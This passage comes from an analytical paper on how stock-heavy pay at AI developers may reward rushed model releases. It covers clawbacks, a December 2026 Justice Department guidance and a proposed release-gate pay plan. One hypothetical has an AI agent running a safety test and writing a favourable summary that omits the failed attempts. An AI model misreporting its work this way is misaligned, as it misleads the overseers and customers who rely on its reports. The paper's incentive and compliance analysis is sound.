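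A company could run its own test by introducing a new bonus plan in 20 of its 40 sales regions, chosen at random, a year before the others. Confirmed bribes would be too rare to show whether the plan worked. If each region had a 5 percent chance of one in a year, the company would expect one case in each group, so even if the plan stopped all bribery, the result might look like chance. The company would learn more by having auditors count a common violation, such as paying an agent whom compliance staff had not approved.

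## How AI developers pay their staff and what the pay rewards

Research on clawbacks mostly concerns a few senior executives at each company. At the leading AI developers, many ordinary employees hold so much stock that a rise in its price can earn them more than any bonus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have any bonus plan that rewards releasing a model sooner. On the public evidence, pay at these companies encourages faster releases only through the value of company stock.

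### Anthropic's pay and its stock listing

More is known about pay at Anthropic than at OpenAI because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to describe its executives' pay to investors. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each. That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Anthropic gives its staff equity mainly as stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually staying at the company.

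When Anthropic listed, it had outstanding options on 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units (RSUs) for another 1.03 billion. Together they were worth about $232.5 billion at the offer price, according to a calculation from the IPO prospectus in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Exercising all the options would cost about $5.2 billion, and taxes would further reduce what holders receive.

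Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average is $43.9 million per employee. This average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because the prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed and the figure excludes shares that employees already own. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites outside estimates, based on a model rather than company records, that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 early employees had more than $100 million.

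None of the employees holding the RSUs had yet met the length-of-service condition. At $83 a share, these units were worth about $85 billion, more than a third of the total. The number of options that had vested is unconfirmed.

Senior executives receive little of their pay as salary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned $18 million in 2025, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report based on the company's filing. His salary was $654,167, less than 4 percent of the total. The company raised his salary to $1.4 million in July 2026.

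Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, also received about 2.9 million RSUs each in 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the units pay out in quarterly installments over several years, as long as the two remain at the company. Some of their awards also depended on the stock listing. That condition rewarded them for taking the company public, which fast growth makes easier, but it was not tied to any particular product.

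These awards are small next to what the founders already own. Each of the seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth at least $22 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The RSUs granted to each Amodei in 2026 were worth about $285 million, a little over 1 percent of the value of those shares. Any conditions the board attached to new awards would therefore affect only a tiny part of a founder's wealth.

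The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their stock to charity, although the pledges are not legally binding. If a founder honors the pledge, a 10 percent rise in the share price adds about $2.2 billion to the stake but only about $450 million to what the founder keeps. The pledge may weaken the personal motive to raise the share price, though a founder may also want a higher price to give more away.

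Existing holders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the initial offering. Newly listed companies usually bar employees from selling for several months, but when Anthropic's staff can sell freely is unconfirmed. Until they sell, their wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

### OpenAI's share sales and special awards

OpenAI is still private, and less is known about its pay. Its employees cannot sell shares on an exchange, so they mainly rely on tender offers, organized sales in which investors or the company buy shares from them. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report citing unnamed sources, describes three of them:

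| Date | Shares sold | Company valuation | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | Not given | Outside investors |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| By August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

According to 李 in *IPO前再套现*, CNBC confirmed OpenAI's latest employee share sale. Such sales let employees turn a rise in valuation into cash while the company is still private. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, before the latest OpenAI sale, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

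OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 percent between the last two sales, but part of that was $122 billion of new money from investors. Excluding that money, existing shares gained at most about 46 percent. An employee who held $1 million of stock in October 2025 and kept it could have gained as much as $460,000 in ten months, which is more than most annual bonuses.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. It also reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule requiring new employees to work for six months before any of their equity vested. One aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. Because their equity can now vest sooner, the company has less unvested equity to cancel.

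In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards of hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, paid quarterly over two years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff about the awards the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, but he attributed them to competition for technical staff. The payment schedule also fits a retention award better than a launch bonus, because people earned the money by staying.

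OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027. OpenAI would then have to publish much more about its executives' pay.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind's employees receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, so a successful AI model usually affects Alphabet's share price less than it would affect the value of a company that sells only AI.

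Annual pay figures can be misleading. KSL reported that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security. His pay was $213.9 million by a second measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares. Part of an award he received in 2022 pays more if Alphabet's shares outperform those of other large US companies. A model release can help him earn the larger payout by raising the share price, but so can a better advertising business.

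Meta also pays much of its technical staff's compensation in stock that vests over four years. In 2025 it offered a small number of AI researchers far more. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher received a package worth about $250 million over four years. Altman claimed that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. A senior Meta executive said Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leaders received offers on that scale. Whether any of these packages depended on delivering a model is unconfirmed.

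SpaceXAI is the AI business within Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which absorbed his AI startup xAI before it went public in June 2026. Musk receives one billion restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars, Fortune (2026) reported. The board divided the award into 15 nearly equal parts, each with its own market-value target, according to another Fortune report (2026).

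Another award to Musk, of about 300 million shares, depends on SpaceX's market value and on building data centers in space. It is the only known executive award at the five developers that depends directly on a technical milestone related to AI. It rewards Musk for adding computing capacity, whether or not SpaceXAI releases a model quickly.

Much of what is known about pay at these companies comes from press reports, which are weaker evidence than filings:

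| Developer | Filings and company statements | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and RSUs; executives' RSUs depend on staying, and some on the listing | Estimates of individual employees' wealth | Whether awards can be cancelled for misconduct |
| OpenAI | A promise not to cancel vested equity | Share sales, special awards and faster vesting | Full vesting schedule and misconduct terms |
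| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's pay for its chief executive | Little on individual awards | Bonus criteria for DeepMind teams |
| Meta | Stock that vests over four years | A few very large packages | Conditions attached to those packages |
| SpaceXAI | Musk's awards | Little on ordinary staff | Staff vesting and bonus terms |

### Whether anyone is paid to release models faster

A bonus for meeting a release date would be the clearest evidence. No such bonus is publicly known at the five developers, but companies rarely publish the bonus criteria of individual teams. A product manager at any of them could have a target such as "release by June" in her performance review without outsiders knowing.

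There is better evidence that developers press staff to release products quickly. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Neither account describes a bonus for meeting a launch date. Managers can create the same pressure through deadlines, promotions or warnings that a competitor is ahead.

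In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. This criticism of the companies' general incentives supports the view that money influences them, but it doesn't show that anyone's pay depends on speed.

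Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed its frontier training by more than a month, EconoTimes reported. The company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Lower expected revenue would normally reduce the share price, and so the wealth of everyone who holds the stock.

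The same disclosure is also evidence that staff equity does not always outweigh safety. Anthropic accepted the delay even though its staff held awards worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But theft of a model could have hurt the share price, so the decision may have served shareholders as well as safety.

OpenAI employees' reaction to Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 suggests how equity might influence a whole workforce. The board fired him while the company was preparing a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and he returned within days. Many of them had money at stake because his departure had put the tender offer at risk. They also had other reasons to object, including loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain its decision, so it is unclear how many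 would have signed if they had held no equity.

Ambition, competition and the need to raise money can all lead executives to rush, even if they have no personal stake in the share price. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, yet the company released products quickly under his leadership. Whether he will receive shares before OpenAI lists is unconfirmed.

### How equity can reward a shortcut

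A hypothetical employee at an AI developer holds $5 million in equity and has a $100,000 annual bonus. She can skip a required safety test so that a model launches on time. The launch will raise the value of her equity by 10 percent, and there is a 5 percent chance that the company will discover she skipped the test and cancel her bonus.

Her gain is $500,000, a hundred times her expected loss of $5,000 (5 percent of $100,000). Better detection would not solve the problem, because even if the company were certain to catch her, she would lose $100,000 and still be $400,000 ahead.

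A penalty can change this result only if it reduces the value of her equity. When the company discovers the skipped test, her equity is worth $5.5 million. The table adds cases in which the share price then falls or she loses all her equity.

| Chance of discovery | What she loses if caught | Average loss | Gain minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bonus | $5,000 | $495,000 |
| 5% | Bonus, and her shares fall 30% | $87,500 | $412,500 |
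| 5% | Bonus and all her equity | $280,000 | $220,000 |
| 30% | Bonus, and her shares fall 30% | $525,000 | −$25,000 |

If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, she gains on average by skipping the test, even if she would lose her bonus and all her equity when caught. The expected loss would outweigh the gain only if she thought the chance was above about 9 percent.

The example overstates her temptation, partly because it assumes that without the shortcut there would be no launch. More often, doing the test would only delay the launch. If launching three months later would still raise the value of her equity by 8 percent, the shortcut earns her only the other 2 percentage points, or $100,000. That is slightly more than her expected loss of $87,500 if discovery would also cut the share price by 30 percent.

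Equity also gives her little reason to stay quiet if she has little power to affect the launch. Suppose she is one of hundreds of engineers, and her objection has a 1 percent chance of delaying it. If a delay would cost her $100,000, objecting costs her only $1,000 on average, and she may worry more about what her manager thinks. Equity gives the few people who decide when a model is ready the strongest financial motive to avoid a delay. They are also likely to hold the most stock at these companies.

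Options can make gambling more attractive than ordinary shares do. Suppose an employee has 100,000 options with an exercise price of $80 when the shares trade at $83. Exercising them now would earn her $300,000. A risky launch has an even chance of moving the share price up or down by $20. If it rises to $103, she can make $2.3 million, and if it falls to $63, she makes nothing. On average she would make $1.15 million, almost four times what she could make now. Someone who owned 100,000 shares would gain nothing on average from the same gamble.

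Most of Anthropic's existing options reward risk only weakly. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so at a share price of $63 they would still be worth about $60 each, and their holders would lose almost as much from a fall as shareholders would. New options granted near the current share price would reward risk much more.

### How equity can discourage a shortcut

Employees who hold equity also lose money when a launch goes badly. Alphabet hurried to respond to ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, which gave a wrong answer in a promotional demonstration. The mistake harmed nobody, but investors reacted quickly, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent on 8 February 2023. An employee with $5 million in Alphabet stock would have lost nearly $400,000 that day.

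Vesting gives employees another reason to care about the company's future. If half of the hypothetical employee's equity vests over the next three years, she cannot sell that half right after the launch, and a problem discovered in the second year will reduce the value of the shares she has yet to receive. She therefore has reason to support a test that finds the problem early, whether it came from her own shortcuts or someone else's.

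Anthropic employees sold less stock in a tender offer earlier in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggested that some preferred to wait for the stock listing. Some employees seem to have been thinking long term, since anyone who expected a scandal would have had a reason to sell. But those who held on may simply have expected a higher price within months.

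This protection works only if the problem becomes known before employees sell, and tender offers and stock listings make it easier to sell first. If the hypothetical employee sells 40 percent of her shares just after the launch, a later 30 percent fall costs her $990,000 instead of $1.65 million. Long vesting also works best on people who hold mostly unvested stock, and worst on early employees whose shares vested years ago.

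Investors also have to react to the problem, and Coffee's finding on corporate fines suggests that they often do not. A mistake with an AI product might injure people who never recover damages from the developer. In that case, the share price gives employees little reason to prevent the mistake.

Equity gives employees a reason to avoid mistakes that investors will notice soon and that will cost the company a great deal. It does much less to discourage employees from skipping a test when the consequences are unlikely, slow to appear or mostly borne by others. A separate penalty would add the most deterrence in those cases.

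### Pay tied to safety or security

None of the five developers is known to make a fixed part of its bonuses depend on safety or security. Microsoft, which sells AI products but is not one of the five, comes closest with the security criteria in its senior leaders' bonuses. Individual performance reviews at the five may well reward safety work, especially for people hired to do it. But a safety researcher who receives company stock gains from a higher share price just as a salesperson does.

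Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the special shares that give the trust this power carry no right to profits. The trustees therefore do not gain financially if the company releases a model early.

That protection does not cover the managers who decide when to release a model. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, which elect the remaining directors. They also own stock worth tens of billions of dollars. The trust can replace directors who ignore safety, but only after its trustees learn of the problem.

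### When OpenAI's exit terms threatened vested equity

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned.

The threat rested on the equity terms, which gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose her vested units. OpenAI's release included the promise not to criticize the company. Company documents also let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers. Because the company was private, an employee shut out of those sales might have no practical way to turn her equity into cash.

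Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Altman said after the report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI removed the provision from its exit papers, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The next month, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees sell as much in tender offers as current employees, after previously holding them to a lower limit.

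OpenAI says it never used the power, but the threat could still keep people quiet. Researchers who judge clawbacks by how often companies recover pay would miss this effect. It also conflicts with the finding that unused clawbacks are weak deterrents. An executive may doubt that a friendly board will pursue her for false accounts, but a departing employee with a 60-day deadline has good reason to believe the company's threat.

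OpenAI's terms took equity from people for refusing to sign, while a misconduct clawback takes it for breaking the law or company rules. Vague wording can erase this difference. Suppose an award lets the company cancel equity for "conduct harmful to the company", and an employee with $5 million in equity discovers that her team falsified a safety test. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will cancel her equity for telling a regulator, her expected loss from reporting is $500,000. That equals the gain from the shortcut in the earlier example, so a clause meant to deter employees from skipping the test could also deter her from reporting the misconduct.

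The *Right to Warn* letter asked developers not to punish criticism about risks by interfering with vested equity. Anthropic has since promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Wage law may also protect vested equity in some states, but an employee who has to sue for it bears the cost and delay.

A stock listing removes one source of pressure, because former employees can sell vested shares on an exchange without the company organizing a sale. The company keeps its power over unvested awards, which at Anthropic included the $85 billion in RSUs outstanding when it listed.

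## Applying the pay tools at an AI developer

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum on evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. No developer is known to have settled a criminal case under this guidance, so any examples must be hypothetical.

### The December 2026 guidance

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the memorandum takes its definition from an existing statute, which is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models that the name suggests. The guidance therefore covers both the developer that trained a chatbot and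 a bank that uses it.

The guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular test, record-keeping method or compliance structure. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. The Department will apply existing criminal law, and unplanned behavior by an AI system is not a crime by itself. Someone responsible must have had the state of mind that the offense requires, such as willful participation or, for some offenses, willful blindness.

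Suppose a developer's AI agent runs a safety test and writes a favorable summary that omits the failed attempts. A manager then forwards the summary to a customer. If nobody had reason to doubt the summary, there is probably no fraud and no wrongdoer whose pay the company could recover. If the manager had seen the failed attempts, or had told his staff to keep the raw results from him, he could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

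Weak controls do not prove a guilty state of mind under most statutes. Robinson notes an exception for laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes some failures to maintain a compliance program criminal. At an AI developer, prosecutors could therefore find that a manager supervised testing badly without finding that he knew of a fraud. The company could still discipline him, but his lost bonus would not have qualified for the pilot's fine credit.

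Smalley's account of the memorandum doesn't mention pay, incentives or discipline, but it is unconfirmed whether the memorandum itself does. Either way, the memorandum supplements the evaluation guidance (ECCP), which already contains the questions about pay. Blanche also addressed the memorandum to the heads of all the Department's components and to every U.S. Attorney, so an office that has never used the evaluation guidance may now consult it in an AI case and find the pay questions.

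The Department prepared the memorandum with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which may revise it as the technology changes. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the Department's main link to a similar White House group. In the Department's announcement, task force co-chair Stephen Weiss urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

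Two parts of the guidance that are not about pay still bear on it, because they cover facts a company needs when deciding whose pay to cut. Prosecutors are to examine what the company allowed an AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risk. They are also to ask whether the company's records reliably show the instructions, warnings and decisions of the people involved, and what the system did. A company that arranged for its AI supplier to store no prompts or outputs may be unable to prove who told an agent to skip a test.

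### Asking about incentives before a release

Prosecutors can adapt the Criminal Division's general questions about pay to the release of an AI model.

**Could the company meet the release date with the promised tests done?** Suppose a developer has promised a customer three tests on the final version of a model. Two take 10 working days each and can run at the same time. The third needs their results and takes 15 days, and the report takes 5 more. The work takes 30 working days in total, but the developer has announced a release 20 days after the final version will be ready. Like a sales quota that nobody can reach honestly, that date is one staff can meet only by dropping a test, shortening one or testing an earlier version of the model.

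The best evidence is the schedule that managers had when they chose the date. It should leave time to fix the model and test it again if it fails, since a schedule without that time works only if the model passes every test. Past releases are also evidence. If a developer has released ten models and no test result has delayed one, the tests may have gone well each time, or managers may not have been willing to wait.

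To see who gains from a launch, a developer could list everyone who can approve or delay a release, along with any bonus that depends on the release, the equity they hold and the date when they can next sell it. Listing only bonuses would be misleading at companies where a 10 percent rise in the share price can be worth more to an employee than a year's salary. The list should include anyone who can widen an AI agent's permissions, because they can also speed up a release by removing a check.

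**Has anyone lost pay for skipping a review?** Suppose a developer's records show 24 releases or updates that went ahead without a required review. Managers approved 20 of these exceptions in writing and gave reasons, but nobody approved the other four. Prosecutors would want to know what happened to the bonuses of the people responsible for those four. A developer that keeps no record of exceptions could not tell them.

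It is just as useful to check whether anyone has lost pay for insisting on a review. A developer could compare the ratings and promotions of employees who formally objected to a release with those of colleagues in similar jobs. With only five or six objectors a year, averages would be unreliable, so someone outside their teams would have to read each case.

### What the EU code of practice adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with incentives more directly. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture among the people who manage serious risks.

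Under the code, one sign of such a culture is that a developer sets incentives, and gives its risk staff enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Other signs are that staff can challenge decisions about risk, that they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

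Prosecutors ask about pay after they suspect a crime, whereas the code applies before anything has gone wrong. But the code doesn't require clawbacks, a minimum amount of deferred pay, or any particular bonus criteria. A developer could plausibly point to a small bonus for safety work while its senior staff held millions of dollars in stock that a fast release would make more valuable.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code does not bind US prosecutors, but what a developer tells European officials about its incentives could become evidence in an American case. If a developer described its risk staff as independent, prosecutors could test that description by looking at who set the staff's bonuses.

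### A hypothetical $40 million fine

Suppose a private AI developer sells a model to a federal agency. The contract requires the model to refuse at least 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests. The model refuses only 91 percent in the final test, but the leader of the testing team changes the figure to 99, and the release goes ahead on time. The developer later discovers the change and agrees to pay a criminal fine of $40 million, which already includes any discount for cooperation.

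Before it settles, the developer takes three steps against the team leader:

- It withholds a $300,000 launch bonus that it had not yet paid.
- It cancels 12,000 unvested stock units, worth $100 each when it granted them and $500 each in its last tender offer.
- It demands $2 million that she received for shares she had already sold.

The example assumes that prosecutors agree to use the pilot's method, though they probably no longer have to. The case could well go to the new Fraud Division, which the pilot never covered.

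Under the pilot, the developer would subtract from its first payment both the pay it had withheld and the pay it was still seeking. The price of the cancelled units then makes a difference of $4.8 million:

| Treatment of the 12,000 units | Credit for the units | Total credit | Payment at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not count | $0 | $2.3 million | $37.7 million |
| Value when granted | $1.2 million | $3.5 million | $36.5 million |
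| Last tender price | $6 million | $8.3 million | $31.7 million |

If the developer then recovered only $500,000 of the $2 million, it would owe another $1.5 million at the end of the term, before any partial credit for the failed attempt. Its total fine would be $38 million with the units at their grant value and $33.2 million with them at the tender price.

The credit would reduce only the criminal fine. According to Robinson, a footnote in the SI guidance cites the Department's power to also bring civil cases under the False Claims Act, which normally allows the government to recover three times its loss. If the agency lost $10 million on the model, the developer could owe $30 million on top of the fine, and taking back the team leader's pay would not reduce that amount.

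### Whether cancelled units count

The pilot memorandum gives credit for compensation that a company has "recouped", and its formula has no rule for equity. The Criminal Division credited Albemarle, SAP and TD Bank for bonuses they withheld, so it did not limit "recouped" to money that a company paid and then got back. That narrower reading would exclude the unvested units and the withheld bonus. None of the three credits is known to have included cancelled stock.

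Unlike withholding cash, cancelling stock units leaves the company with no extra money. It benefits the other shareholders, who own a slightly larger part of the company when it issues 12,000 fewer shares. The pilot aimed to shift some of the burden of a fine from shareholders to wrongdoers. Cancelling the units does this, so there is a reasonable case for counting them.

That case is weaker if the team leader would have lost the units anyway. Most unvested units lapse when an employee leaves, whatever the reason. If the developer dismissed her for the false test result, it might be able to call the ordinary lapse a penalty and claim $6 million for it at no loss to itself. Prosecutors could fairly ask what she lost beyond what any departing employee would have lost. The developer would have a better claim if she had qualified for retirement terms that let her units keep vesting after she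 left.

Prosecutors would also need to know what happened to the units afterwards. If the developer gave her 12,000 new units under a consulting contract, it should receive no credit.

### Choosing a price for private stock

If the units do count, there is a case for either price. The grant value of $1.2 million is easy to verify, and the developer cannot change it later. It also reflects what the developer thought it was paying her. But it greatly understates what she lost, and a developer would get the same credit for cancelling her units whether they had become worth $6 million or nothing.

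The tender price of $500 is closer to what she could have received if the units had vested and the company had let her sell them, and closer to the benefit to the other shareholders. But the last tender offer may be a year old, or may predate the discovery that the test result was false. If investors paid $500 partly because they believed that result, the employee's fraud would increase the developer's credit.

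An independent appraisal made after the discovery would avoid some of these problems. Private companies already commission appraisals of their ordinary shares to price employees' stock options for tax purposes. If an appraiser valued the units at $4 million, the developer would pay $33.7 million at signing. An appraisal is still an opinion, and the developer chooses and pays the appraiser, so prosecutors might want to approve the appraiser.

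A listed company such as Anthropic has a daily share price, but it can still choose when to cancel an award. If it waits two months and the price rises by 20 percent, a $6 million credit becomes $7.2 million. Using the average share price over the 30 days after the company announces the misconduct would leave less room to choose a convenient date.

The $2 million from shares she sold raises a similar problem. Suppose the shares were worth $800,000 when they became hers and she sold them two years later. The whole $2 million came from her stock award, but $1.2 million of it came from a rise in the share price while she owned them. Prosecutors might regard that part as an investment gain and allow credit only for the $800,000. The pilot memorandum does not settle this either.

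A developer's credit could be a much larger share of its fine than any credit the Department has granted. The three known credits were all below 1 percent of the fine. In the example, the credit is about 9 percent of the fine if the stock is valued at grant and 21 percent if it is valued at the tender price. At its listing, Anthropic's outstanding employee awards averaged more per person than the entire hypothetical fine, though many had presumably vested already. The pilot memorandum sets no upper limit on the credit, so at the market price a developer could in theory offset most of its fine by cancelling one senior person's unvested stock.

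That possibility would give a company a strong reason to blame whoever has the most unvested stock. A developer and prosecutors who want to use the credit should therefore set an upper limit as well as a price in the settlement. They should also specify what happens if the employee sues and wins the units back. Otherwise the company might keep a $6 million credit for a penalty that a court has reversed.

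### Finding the culpable supervisor

A supervisor was culpable under the pilot only if they had authority over the wrongdoers or their "business area" and knew of the misconduct or were willfully blind to it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Carelessness, or even recklessness, is not enough.

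Several people at the hypothetical developer handled the false result:

| Person | Authority over the testing team | What the person knew or did | Whether their pay would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Yes | Changed the figure | Yes, as a wrongdoer |
| Head of testing | Yes | Heard from two engineers that the figure looked false, and told them not to send him the raw results | Probably, as willfully blind |
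| Product manager | No | Set a date that left too little time for the tests | Probably not |
| Sales director | No | Sent the figure to the agency and believed it | No |
| Chief executive | Yes | Approved the release after reading a summary | No, unless she had avoided learning more |

The product manager is the hardest case. She did not supervise the testing team, but she may have caused more of the pressure than anyone else. She had authority over the "business area" only if that term means the whole product rather than the testing department. Even then, the developer would have to show that she knew of the false figure or deliberately avoided learning about it. Knowing that the schedule was tight would not be enough. If she told the team leader to report 99 percent whatever the test found, she took part in the fraud, and her rank does not matter.

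Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. One engineer may know that the test used an earlier version of the model, while a contract manager knows that the agency was promised a test of the final version. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of that approach, but where a court accepts it, a company could be convicted even if it has no employee whose pay would qualify it for the credit.

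A developer can reduce the confusion by naming one person for each required test and one for the release decision. Each should confirm in writing what they checked and on which version of the model. The SI guidance already directs prosecutors to find out who was responsible for oversight. People may sign whatever they receive, though. The head of testing's signature proves that he accepted responsibility, but the engineers' messages to him are better evidence of what he knew.

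### A pay plan for releasing models

A developer could reduce the temptation to skip tests by having each release independently checked, keeping the right to cancel pay later, and protecting employees who slow a release down. No developer is known to use this exact combination, so the figures here test only its logic.

The independent check, or release gate, would be a small panel that reports to the board and can delay a release until the required tests are done. Its members should not work for the product team. The chief executive could overrule the panel, but only by giving the board written reasons.

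Panel members also need different pay. A reviewer with $2 million in company stock gains $200,000 if a launch raises the share price by 10 percent. The developer could pay reviewers in cash or fixed-dollar awards, and choose people who own little stock. Anthropic's trustees have this kind of independence, but they do not approve individual releases. Reviewers without stock may become too cautious, since they will be blamed for a bad release and gain nothing from a good one. A deadline of perhaps ten working days for each decision, with written reasons for any delay, would limit that problem.

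The second part is a hold-back for employees who certify tests or approve releases. The developer would keep part of each new stock award for some time after it would normally vest, and could cancel that part for misconduct. The hold-back period should depend on how long problems usually take to emerge. A customer may discover a false test result within months by running its own tests, while harm to users or the theft of a poorly protected model may take years to discover. A developer might release half of the held-back stock after one year and the other half after two, and keep it longer only if an investigation is open.

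The award has to contain this condition from the start, so the plan could not cancel stock that founders and early employees already own. The plan should cancel stock because of what a person did, such as falsifying a test, and not merely because harm occurred. Otherwise, an honest employee could lose a large sum through bad luck.

Suppose the employee from the earlier example, with her $5 million in equity and $100,000 bonus, now skips a test and reports that the model passed. The shortcut again earns her $500,000 if the honest alternative was no launch, or $100,000 if it was a launch three months later. Without a gate, the developer has a 5 percent chance of discovering the lie after the launch. With a gate, the panel repeats 6 randomly chosen tests of the 20 required, which gives it a 30 percent chance of finding the false result and stopping the launch. The hold-back covers $2 million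 of her equity.

| Design | Net gain if the alternative was no launch | Net gain if the alternative was a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at risk only | $495,000 | $95,000 |
| Hold-back without a gate | $385,000 | −$15,000 |
| Gate without a hold-back | $320,000 | $40,000 |
| Gate and hold-back | −$280,000 | −$560,000 |

In the last row, she has a 70 percent chance of gaining $500,000, or $350,000 on average. She also has a 30 percent chance of losing her bonus and $2 million in stock, for an average loss of $630,000. The two rows with a gate leave out the small chance of discovery after launch.

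Only the combination makes the shortcut unprofitable in both cases. This result depends on the invented figures but is not very sensitive to them. If 4 of the 20 tests were repeated instead of 6, lying would still leave her slightly worse off when the alternative was no launch. The hold-back could do little to deter someone with $50 million in vested stock, so the gate would have to provide most of the protection in that case.

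### Protecting people who delay a launch

A launch bonus can put one employee under pressure from all her colleagues. When 20 people each receive a $300,000 bonus only if the model launches in June, an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing puts $6 million in bonuses at risk. The developer could instead pay the bonus once the team has finished the tests and the panel has made its decision, whether or not the panel approves the release. Her objection would then not cost her colleagues their bonuses, though they might still complain about the effect on their stock.

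The plan should protect anyone who delays a launch in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. Someone outside the product team should check that employee's next performance rating and stock award. The award terms should also state that giving information to a regulator is never a reason to cancel equity.

Federal law already gives some protection in a case like the hypothetical. An employee who reports a fraud on the government can bring a False Claims Act case on its behalf, and normally receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. If the developer punishes her for trying to stop the fraud, she can seek her job back and twice her lost pay. According to Appel, the Fraud Division also plans a whistleblower program to encourage substantial tips about business fraud.

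These rewards give developers a practical reason to treat internal reports well. An engineer who thinks her stock is safe may go to the release panel first, and the company can then correct the figure before the agency relies on it. If she fears losing $5 million in equity, she may stay silent or go straight to the government.

It is harder to decide how much pay to take back from someone who took part in the misconduct and then reported it. Taking all of it would discourage people from coming forward, but taking none would reward those who commit a fraud and report it after selling their shares. A developer could promise in advance to reduce the penalty by a fixed fraction, such as half, for anyone who makes a full report before someone else discovers the problem.

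Prosecutors could write parts of this plan into a settlement as compliance criteria. They would probably have to negotiate the details, because the SI guidance expressly does not require any particular testing method or compliance structure. A clause that bars bonuses for meeting a release date when required tests are unfinished would fit that policy better than one that specifies which tests the developer must run.

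### Objections and replies

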